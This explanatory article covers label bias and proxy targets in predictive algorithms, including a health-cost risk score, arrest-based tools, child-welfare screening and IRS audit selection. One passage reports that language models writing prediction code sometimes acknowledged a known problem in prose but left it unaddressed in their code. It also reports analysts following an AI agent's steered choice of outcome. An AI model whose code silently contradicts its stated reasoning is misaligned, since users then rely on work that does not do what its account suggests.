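# Proxy variables and label bias in algorithmic decisions, and how to evaluate outcomes after deployment

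## What an algorithm predicts and what the decision needs

Hospitals, lenders, tax agencies and child-welfare offices use predictive algorithms to help decide who gets a scarce service and who faces an audit or investigation. These algorithms predict things that organisations record, such as medical bills, missed repayments or arrests. The people who run the programmes usually care about something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient is or whether a defendant will commit another crime. If the record understates illness more in one group than in another, a model can predict the record very accurately while the programme turns away people who are just as ill as those it accepts. Research on this problem, called label bias, covers how to choose what to predict, audit and repair existing systems, and measure what happens to people after deployment.

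### How a record becomes a decision

Suppose a health insurer can afford to give a few hundred patients extra help, such as a weekly phone call from a nurse. From old records, its analysts collect each patient's *inputs* from one year (age, diagnoses, prescriptions, past bills) and one variable from the year after, the *training label*. A fitting procedure then searches for the rule that turns the inputs into a number as close as possible to the label. The analysts apply that rule to today's patients, whose next year has not happened yet, to give each one a *score*. Staff set a *cut-off*, the score at which the decision changes. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that run such systems, describes care programmes with two cut-offs, one that puts the top few percent of patients on a fast track and one that removes those at the bottom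 from consideration.

Under the usual criterion, which penalises squared errors, the best possible rule gives each patient the average label among all patients with the same inputs. The score is therefore an estimate of E[Y | X], the expected value of the label Y given the inputs X. The programme's purpose affects this quantity only through someone's choice of Y.

### The ideal target and its stand-in

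The *ideal target* is the quantity on which the decision should depend, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For the care programme, the *Playbook* describes this as health needs for which extra help can make a difference. No database records that, so analysts train the algorithm on a recorded quantity instead. A training label that stands in for the ideal target is a *proxy label*. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several examples in which cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

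It is easy to confuse a target with the variable used to measure it. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn that a target is "not interchangeable with the variable that operationalizes it". Their example is a documented diagnosis used as a proxy for a disease. A diagnosis is in the record because a patient got an appointment, a doctor ordered a test and somebody entered a code. Anything that makes those steps less likely for some patients also makes their disease less likely to appear in the label.

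Since nobody observes the ideal target, the data alone cannot show which proxy is best. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the common workaround, which is to choose one reasonable proxy, treat it as the target and measure the model's performance against it. The conclusion about the model can then depend heavily on the choice of proxy.

### Random error and error that follows the group

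Write T for the ideal target, in the same units as the label. Then the label is the true value plus an error:

Y = T + e

Take averages among people with the same inputs, and the score splits in the same way:

E[Y | X] = E[T | X] + E[e | X]

Whether a model that predicts the label also predicts the target depends on the last term. Suppose the error is pure chance, as when one patient's bill happens to land in December and another's in January. Among many patients with the same inputs, the overstatements and understatements cancel, so the last term is zero and a model that predicts the label also predicts the target. Analysts still need more data to find the same pattern, and individual predictions look less accurate when checked against noisy labels, but the noise doesn't systematically raise or lower predictions for any particular kind of patient. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate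 Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proves a version of this for linear regression. If the error is uncorrelated with the inputs and with the true outcome, fitting the model to the proxy gives, in expectation, the same coefficients as fitting it to the true outcome.

If the error depends on the inputs, the last term no longer vanishes, and the fitted rule absorbs it. Mikhaeil and colleagues show that the prediction errors then also correlate with the inputs and lower accuracy on the true outcome. Their example is a survey that records whether people have a diabetes diagnosis. They assume that people without insurance need worse symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. A model that predicts diagnoses therefore understates uninsured people's risk, and a screening programme that relied on it would miss some undiagnosed cases.

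Arrest records likewise depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so two people with identical conduct can have different labels. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

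Researchers use the term *label bias* in slightly different ways. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply it to any systematic measurement error in the outcome. For questions of discrimination, it is more important whether the gap between the proxy label and the ideal target differs systematically between groups, which is a narrower sense of the term. The *Playbook* calls this bias "label choice bias" when it comes from picking the wrong variable to predict, which emphasizes that someone chose the variable and could have chosen another.

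### Two groups with the same need

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people and the same distribution of need for care, measured on a scale from 2 to 10. A year's care costs $1,000 per unit of need in group A but $700 in group B, because people in B get less care for the same illness. An insurer's model predicts next year's cost perfectly, and the insurer offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is $6,000 or more.

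| Need | People in each group | Cost per person in A | Cost per person in B | Who gets an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | $2,000 | $1,400 | nobody |
| 4 | 300 | $4,000 | $2,800 | nobody |
| 6 | 150 | $6,000 | $4,200 | A only |
| 8 | 100 | $8,000 | $5,600 | A only |
| 10 | 50 | $10,000 | $7,000 | A and B |

The programme takes 300 people from A and 50 from B. Members of A are admitted at need 6, but members of B are admitted only at need 10. This leaves out 250 people in B who are as ill as people admitted from A. The ranking is also wrong, because someone in B with need 8 scores $5,600 and ranks below someone in A with need 6.

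Let T be $1,000 times need, the price of care at group A's level. The error e is then zero for everyone in group A and minus $300 times need in group B. In group B it runs from minus $600 for the healthiest members to minus $3,000 for the sickest, so the label understates T most for the people the programme most wants to reach.

Two variations show that the harm here comes from the difference between the groups. First, suppose care costs $1,000 per unit of need in both groups, but each bill has a random error and is equally likely to be $1,000 too high or $1,000 too low. No input predicts the error, so the best score for a person with need 6 is still $6,000, and the programme takes 300 people from each group. Now suppose instead that care costs $700 per unit in both groups. The label understates everyone's need, and the programme takes only 50 people from each group. It misses many ill people,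 but equally in both groups, and nobody ranks above someone with greater need.

In the original version, checking the model against cost would reveal no problem, because its predictions are exactly right for every person in both groups. Passi and Barocas (2019) explain in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that testing on fresh data does not help either, because the test labels normally come from the same process as the training labels. Performance figures therefore measure how well the model predicts the label, not how well it predicts the true outcome. The *Playbook* says that no basic check will reveal a wrong target. A person has to state the ideal target and compare the scores with it.

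The example is deliberately simplified. Real groups often differ in need as well as in the care they get, and nobody predicts cost perfectly. Because both groups in the example have the same need, the whole gap of 250 places must come from the label.

### Input proxies and missing data

The word "proxy" has a second use in this field, which causes a lot of confusion. An *input proxy* is a model input that carries information about group membership, such as a postcode or a name on a CV. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company whose tool estimated which employees would soon leave. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace, but Evolv removed it because residential segregation ties distance to race. The concern was with this input, as the label, whether somebody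 left the job, may have been just what the employers wanted to know. A proxy label concerns what the model predicts, and it can be wrong even when no single input looks suspicious.

Under-representation is a separate problem, in which the training data contain too few people from a group for the model to work well on them. The *Playbook* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin and use an algorithm to estimate blood oxygen. The devices estimated the right quantity but performed poorly in Black patients, probably because their developers had relied mainly on white patients. Better data can fix this kind of problem. In the two-group example, more records from group B would not help, because they would still show that its members cost $700 per unit of need.

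These faults can also work together. To predict cost perfectly, the model in the example needs inputs that distinguish A from B among people with equal need, and last year's bills would be enough. The input proxy then lets the model reproduce the biased label's error for the people it affects.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much each fault matters by deliberately corrupting good data from five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. In the training data, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, flipped a chosen share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made input proxies stronger or weaker. They left the test data intact to measure the true effect on each group. Under-representation led to less discrimination than the literature generally assumes, while label bias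 combined with input proxies could do far more harm. Because the researchers added the faults themselves, the experiment shows how much damage each can do but not how common each is in practice. The best source here on frequency is the *Playbook*, whose writers had worked with dozens of organisations and found wrong targets "far more common" than right targets predicted badly. That is a practitioners' impression, mostly from health care, and they give no count.

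### Where the idea came from

Statisticians have long worried about mismeasured outcomes. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article first circulated in 2014, brought a wide audience to the argument that the choice of outcome could itself be a source of discrimination. It called this outcome the "target variable". An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must define "good" as something measurable, and Barocas and Selbst had told the Commission in 2015 that reasonable people will disagree about how. Some definitions can disadvantage a protected group more than others. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts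 them at a disadvantage, even when they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

Economists came to the problem through work on medicine. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) observed that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that a model fitted to such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. The use of health cost as a substitute for health need became the standard example. Their later paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), treats the mismeasured proxy as a separate mechanism of racial bias, harder to detect than the others in the literature.

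After six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas concluded that organisations can end up with a bad target because the target emerges from negotiation. One project concerned special financing for car buyers. According to *Tempo* (2025), which retells the case, the team tried a series of stand-in outcomes, weighing the relevance of each against how accurately a model could predict it. Even the most promising one gave accuracy "at best, slightly better than a coin flip", and the project failed. Passi and Barocas found that such teams rarely choose a target with explicit ethical considerations in mind. A team under pressure to predict accurately has an obvious reason to prefer an outcome that is easy to predict, such as group A and group B's medical bills.

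Language models can now influence which outcome analysts choose to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. They also asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings where past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes. In child welfare, for example, a child may come to no further harm because caseworkers investigated and helped, and so look low-risk in the data. To decide whether to intervene, caseworkers need an estimate of the child's risk without any intervention.

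When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, none of the six models in the first round addressed it in the child-welfare or health settings. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health responses. More than half of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged the problem in prose but did not address it in the code. These models nearly always wrote suitable code when the prompt plainly described the intervention and the intended use. Zhang and Coston chose this problem partly because, under suitable conditions, it can be fixed by training only on people who received the decision in question. They left for further study the problem of proxy outcomes, such as cost used in place of need, which has no such ready remedy.

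## Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The standard example of label bias is a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, and traced the gap to the developer's decision to predict medical spending. Outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the training label and the patients' later health records, so it could measure the bias and find its cause.

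### The score and the patients

Health systems use the score to help choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, which could be wrong even if the score measured need accurately.

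The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its developer left race out of the inputs. The researchers did not name the developer, but Senator Ron Wyden identified it at a 2024 hearing as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group (hearing record published as Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026).

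The study covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The hospital ran the algorithm three times a year, Obermeyer said in an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* (2023). Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor received background information and decided whether the programme would help. The hospital did not consider patients below the 55th percentile.

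### Equal costs, unequal illness

A score has *calibration by group* if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For a score R and an outcome Y, this means:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The result depends on which outcome is used as Y. The researchers ran the comparison with next year's costs, the algorithm's own label, and again with several measures of illness from the hospital's electronic records. These served as *reference outcomes*, which are separate measures closer to the ideal target.

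The score was well calibrated for costs. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs would have found differences of 3% and 4%, and no sign that the score was unfair to Black patients.

In the comparison with illness, by contrast, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated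 that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in overall mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference. Some patients were already getting extra care when the hospital took these measurements, so the researchers also ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme.

Black patients had lower health costs than white patients who were just as ill, like group B in the previous section's example. The gap was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

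Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or to take time away from work and children, and that some Black patients receive worse treatment from doctors or have good reasons to distrust them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. They could not tell from their own data how much each cause contributes.

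Average scores alone would have hidden the problem. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 per person against 1.20), but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and their care cost 12% more on average. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so someone who compared only these shares might conclude that the algorithm favoured them. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) reported that Black patients tended to get lower scores, which is true only among equally ill patients.

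### Changing only the label

To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, all with the same method and without using race. One predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The team trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

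| Training label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three were reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the others, so accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of them. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more, and the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Only the label changed, so it must account for that difference. The experiment cannot show that 26.7% is the right share, because that depends on how well a count of chronic conditions measures need.

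### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The study's abstract puts Black patients' share of those who get extra help at 17.7%, and says that it would be 46.5% without the disparity. The 46.5% figure, the study's best-known number, comes from a simulation in which nobody trained a new model, but it is easily mistaken for the result of retraining the algorithm on a better label. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Is That AI Racist?*, a podcast page from Harvard Law School, presents it as the share that an unbiased algorithm would select.

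The simulation starts with the patients above the 97th percentile. It compares a white patient above that cut-off with a Black patient below it and swaps them if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. It repeats this until the white patients just above the cut-off are as ill as the Black patients just below it.

The invented insurer from the previous section admitted 300 people from group A, including 150 at need 6, and 50 from group B, all at need 10. The procedure would replace 100 of the people from A at need 6 with the 100 people from B at need 8. It would then stop, because the healthiest person admitted from A and the sickest person not admitted from B would both have need 6. Group B's share of the 350 places would rise from 14% to 43% without any change to the insurer's model.

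The simulation is likely to give a higher figure than a new label would at the real hospital, for two reasons. It uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's claims. It also never replaces a Black patient with a sicker white one. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the health gap at the cut-off. The label experiment is a better guide to the likely effect of a new label at this hospital. In that experiment, the share rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

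The abstract's phrase "receiving additional help" can also mislead. The 17.7% and 46.5% figures describe patients who qualify automatically, but enrollment depended largely on doctors.

### What the doctors corrected

Doctors could have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To estimate the doctors' effect, the researchers simulated a programme that took the same proportion of patients from each percentile of the score but picked them at random. In the simulation, 18.3% were Black. The researchers concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the doctors' effect, since by their own test chance could easily produce a gap of this size (P = 0.83).

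When the simulated programme instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, Black patients made up a much larger share of those enrolled, at 26.9%. The simulations ignore some practical limits on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends, so doctors may not have been able to make all of these choices. Still, having a person review the scores did little to protect Black patients here.

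### The manufacturer's version

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tested a fix together, keeping the inputs and training process but replacing future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is good evidence that a developer can remove most of this kind of bias without using new statistical methods or dropping cost entirely. But the test used stored data, and when the paper appeared, putting an improved version into the product was still a goal.

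In the podcast interview *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* (Williams, 2024), Obermeyer recalled that the company's technical staff were glad to have the chance to fix the problem. He said the company's response then "took a turn for the worse", which he attributed to its legal and risk management departments.

### Objections

Care management partly aims to save money, so Obermeyer and colleagues agree that cost was a reasonable thing to predict. But an organisation that cared only about savings would do better to predict emergency and hospital costs than total costs. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total costs also include many things that extra help cannot prevent, such as planned operations. In the label experiment, the patients selected by the model that predicted emergency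 and hospital costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the total-cost model. That model also selected a larger share of Black patients than the total-cost model did. The patients selected by the model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for almost as much of the emergency and hospital costs as those selected by the total-cost model.

In the interview with Williams, Obermeyer also argued that even a completely cynical insurer should not predict cost. He said the savings come from finding people who spend little now because they cannot get care, and who will need very expensive treatment later. This is plausible, but the 2019 study did not test it. The researchers did not measure savings, and they compared each score with only one year of later costs. The choice between the other two models depends on whether the programme aims to reduce preventable spending, for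 which the model trained on avoidable costs is better, or to reach more people with chronic illness, for which the model trained on chronic conditions is better.

The count of chronic conditions has some of the same faults as cost, because recorded diagnoses also depend on access to care. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is wider than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8, and a model trained on the count will still understate Black patients' needs. The count could also overstate the gap, because Black patients in the sample had more emergency visits and days in hospital, which gave doctors more occasions to record a diagnosis.

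The laboratory results help with this because a blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. But only patients who were tested have results, and if Black patients tend to be tested later in an illness, the recorded results will look worse than the average for all Black patients. Such errors could explain the whole finding only if they skewed the condition count, blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia all in the same direction. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Black patients were sicker than White patients at the same score, though the size of the gap is less certain.

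The main data also come from a single hospital. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) warns that the findings may not apply elsewhere and attributes this caution to the study's researchers. In their own paper, however, the researchers emphasise that the algorithm is typical of the industry. They cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

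The manufacturer's replication found the same kind of excess illness in national data, which answers much of this objection. But it covered only commercially insured patients and reported a single measure of bias. The findings on laboratory results and doctors' decisions, and the comparison of three labels, are still based on data from one hospital.

The study's main comparison is also limited to Black and white patients. In written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that the same bias will affect any group that gets less care than it needs, including poorer, rural and less educated patients. The mechanism makes that likely, but there is less evidence for it. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) finds that bias against Black patients has been studied in the most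 depth and that research on other groups has gaps.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

Later work supports the finding that the cost label is the source of the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) used a new measure of bias, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. When total cost defined high risk, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white high-risk patients. When chronic conditions defined it, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, however, racial differences remained with either label.

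Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 data, using a synthetic version that the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the label but gave one model only current health information, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, this model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year than a model with all the inputs did. It also selected more Black patients. A health system with no better label than cost could reduce the harm this way, though the label would still be wrong.

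Researchers continued to build models to predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients* (2024) describes such models for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers checked for racial bias by comparing predicted costs with recorded costs in each group. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have done well on that check.

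Nobody appears to have published a count of the cost-based scores still used to select patients in 2026. Such tools were common. In the 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, Obermeyer said the algorithm he had studied was used to screen 70 million people a year, by its maker's estimate, and that all the algorithms that work the same way were used to screen 150 million.

Some of these algorithms have changed. Obermeyer told TIME in 2023 that his team had worked with some of the companies and "undid a lot of that bias". But in his testimony a few months later, he wrote that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", and that many developers still present predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He asked Congress to stop this. Both statements can be true if some companies fixed their products and others did not. He is well placed to know, having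 worked with regulators and state attorneys general, but he did not name the products. He also has an interest in the subject, because he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms.

His testimony is now almost three years old, but in June 2026 the health policy organisation KFF released a podcast episode with him, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (KFF, 2026), about how far the industry had come. Biased scores have not become easier to discover since then. In November 2026, Runquist wrote that US health systems were adopting AI faster than they were building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government was narrowing its requirements. Some health systems therefore probably still rank patients by predicted cost, and some of their staff probably believe the score measures need.

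## Choosing the target before choosing the model

The 2019 hospital study showed how much the choice of label matters. An organisation can choose the label before anyone trains a model. But first it has to know which algorithms it uses and what each one predicts, and many organisations don't.

### Listing the algorithms and what they predict

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues therefore begins with an inventory of the organisation's algorithms. Staff may not think of a number on their screen as an algorithm, so the guide defines the word broadly, as any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision. An analyst asks people across the organisation what decisions they make and what helps them make those decisions, and searches databases for variables with names like "score", "risk" or "index". A senior person then keeps the list up to date.

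For each entry, the analyst writes down the decision the algorithm informs, the ideal target for that decision and the variable the algorithm actually predicts. Writing the ideal target before looking up the variable is best, because anyone who already knows that a tool predicts cost will be tempted to describe the goal in terms of cost. The variable can be hard to find. In the guide's illustration, the head of a health team calls a tool a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk". The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's medical spending.

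The analyst then asks how the gap between the two targets could differ by group. The table below adapts five of the guide's six cases, leaving out the cost-based score from the previous section.

| Tool and decision | Ideal target | What it really measures or predicts | How the gap could differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index: who gets seen first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of resources, depending on race and insurance |
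| No-show prediction: how a clinic schedules appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to getting there |
| 6-Clicks mobility score: where a patient goes after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same mobility score has a larger impact on people with little money |
| Disease prediction: who gets preventive care | A new disease | A diagnosis code in an insurance transaction | The chance of getting a code depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
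| Kellgren-Lawrence grade: how bad a patient's knee arthritis is | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups |

The *Playbook* rates the risk of bias as "high" in all six cases, as one would expect of teaching examples. Ratings in a real inventory should vary, because they are meant to show which algorithms to check first.

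Filling in the table only identifies suspected problems. The guide describes how its team tested one of them, in emergency triage, with a large academic medical centre. Doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By this measure, the existing index caught critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

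The decision also determined which errors mattered most. Quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, so the team concentrated on *sensitivity*, the share of patients with critical conditions that the index flags. Wrongly selecting a patient does more harm in a care programme with few places, because that patient takes a place from someone who needs it.

### Testing a proxy

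Social scientists call something like "health need" or "creditworthiness" a *construct*, meaning a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. They have long had tests for whether a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that people who build algorithms should use these tests too. Three questions from measurement theory are especially useful for a proxy label.

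One test of a proxy is whether it covers the whole concept (*content validity*). The X-ray grade does badly on this test if a knee can hurt for reasons the grade doesn't capture. Another is whether the proxy agrees with other measures of the same thing (*convergent validity*). Health cost does fairly well on this one, since sick people usually cost more to treat. The last test, which health cost fails, is whether a given value means the same thing in every group (*measurement invariance*).

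A proxy can score high on agreement and still fail on invariance. In the invented example with groups A and B, the correlation between cost and need is 0.94 across all 2,000 people, where 1 would be perfect, and exactly 1 within each group. An analyst who reported only these figures would call cost an excellent proxy and miss the bias against group B. To find it, the analyst has to compare the needs of people in A and B who have the same cost.

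These tests don't assess whether the concept is the right target. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that construct validity concerns only whether a measure captures its concept.

### Arrests and removals from home

Police and courts use tools that predict arrests as a proxy for offending. Since arrests depend partly on where police patrol, the proxy is likely to be worst for offences that police discover by looking for them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and about equally common among Black and white residents, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas. When Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on those records, it targeted Black residents at about twice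 the rate of white residents. Survey answers are also a proxy, and these measure drug use rather than dealing, but neither problem seems likely to explain a difference this large.

Arrests seem to be a better proxy for serious violence. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021) compared the race of people arrested with the race of offenders as described by victims. It found no statistically significant difference for the most serious non-fatal violent crimes. A model that predicts arrests for violence therefore probably has less racial label bias than one that predicts any arrest, though it still misses offences that never lead to an arrest.

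Child-welfare agencies want to know whether a child will come to harm. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff in the county around Pittsburgh decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, but it predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is an official decision, so the predictions reflect how the authorities tend to act as well as the dangers to children. If nobody discovers that a child is being abused, that child gets the same label as a safe one.

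An investigation can also affect the proxy and the target in opposite directions. It gives caseworkers more opportunity to find grounds for removing the child, but it may make the child safer. Guerdan and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving their health.

There is some evidence that the Allegheny scores track real harm. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) found that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores, which supports the tool's convergent validity. It is harder to tell whether the same score means the same danger in every group, because hospital records include only injuries that someone sought treatment for. A randomised trial of a child-protection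 tool, covered in a later section, also used children's injuries as an outcome.

### Whom the US tax agency audits

The main dispute about arrests and removals is how well these proxies measure their targets. Tax audits raise a different problem, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could reasonably choose either of two targets that have opposite effects on Black taxpayers.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 IRS audits of those returns. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and gave their main results as ranges. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the low end, the audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Results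 for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Most of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and number of children. If the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. The IRS audits people who claim the credit far more often than people who don't, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. In the main calculation, this explains about a fifth of the gap, and at least 70% comes from Black claimants being audited more often than other claimants. Other ways of splitting the gap give between 32% and 83% for that second share. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

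The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of claimants by mail, and about two thirds take place before it pays the refund. These audits can be hard on poor families, who usually have to wait for the money until the audit ends. If they don't reply in time, the IRS generally rejects the claim.

Software selects most of these returns without using race. The gap could exist because Black claimants underpay by more, but ordinary audits cannot test this because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to audit, a problem called *selective labels*. The IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year, checking them almost line by line. The researchers combined nearly 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014 with the ordinary ones and compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. The IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpayment.

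### Overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax

The Dependent Database, the IRS's main system for choosing which claimants to audit, looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. It could instead look for all unpaid tax, which includes tax on unreported income as well as overclaimed credits. To compare the two targets, Elzayn and colleagues simulated auditing 1.45% of the claimants in the random sample, whose errors were already known. This matched the actual audit rate for claimants. For each target, they tested a realistic model, which used information the IRS has before an audit, and a perfect one, which ranked returns by what an audit would find.

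| Target and model | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audited return | Returns with a wrongly claimed dependant | Returns with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, realistic | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33.1% | 31.4% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Total unpaid tax, realistic | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 3.6% | 83.9% |
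| Total unpaid tax, perfect | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27.1% | 85.7% |

The IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, close to the rates in the first row. Changing the target to total unpaid tax reverses the gap.

This happens because the two targets identify different mistakes. Large overclaims of credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The random audits found this error on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that family structure is part of the reason. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules can prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

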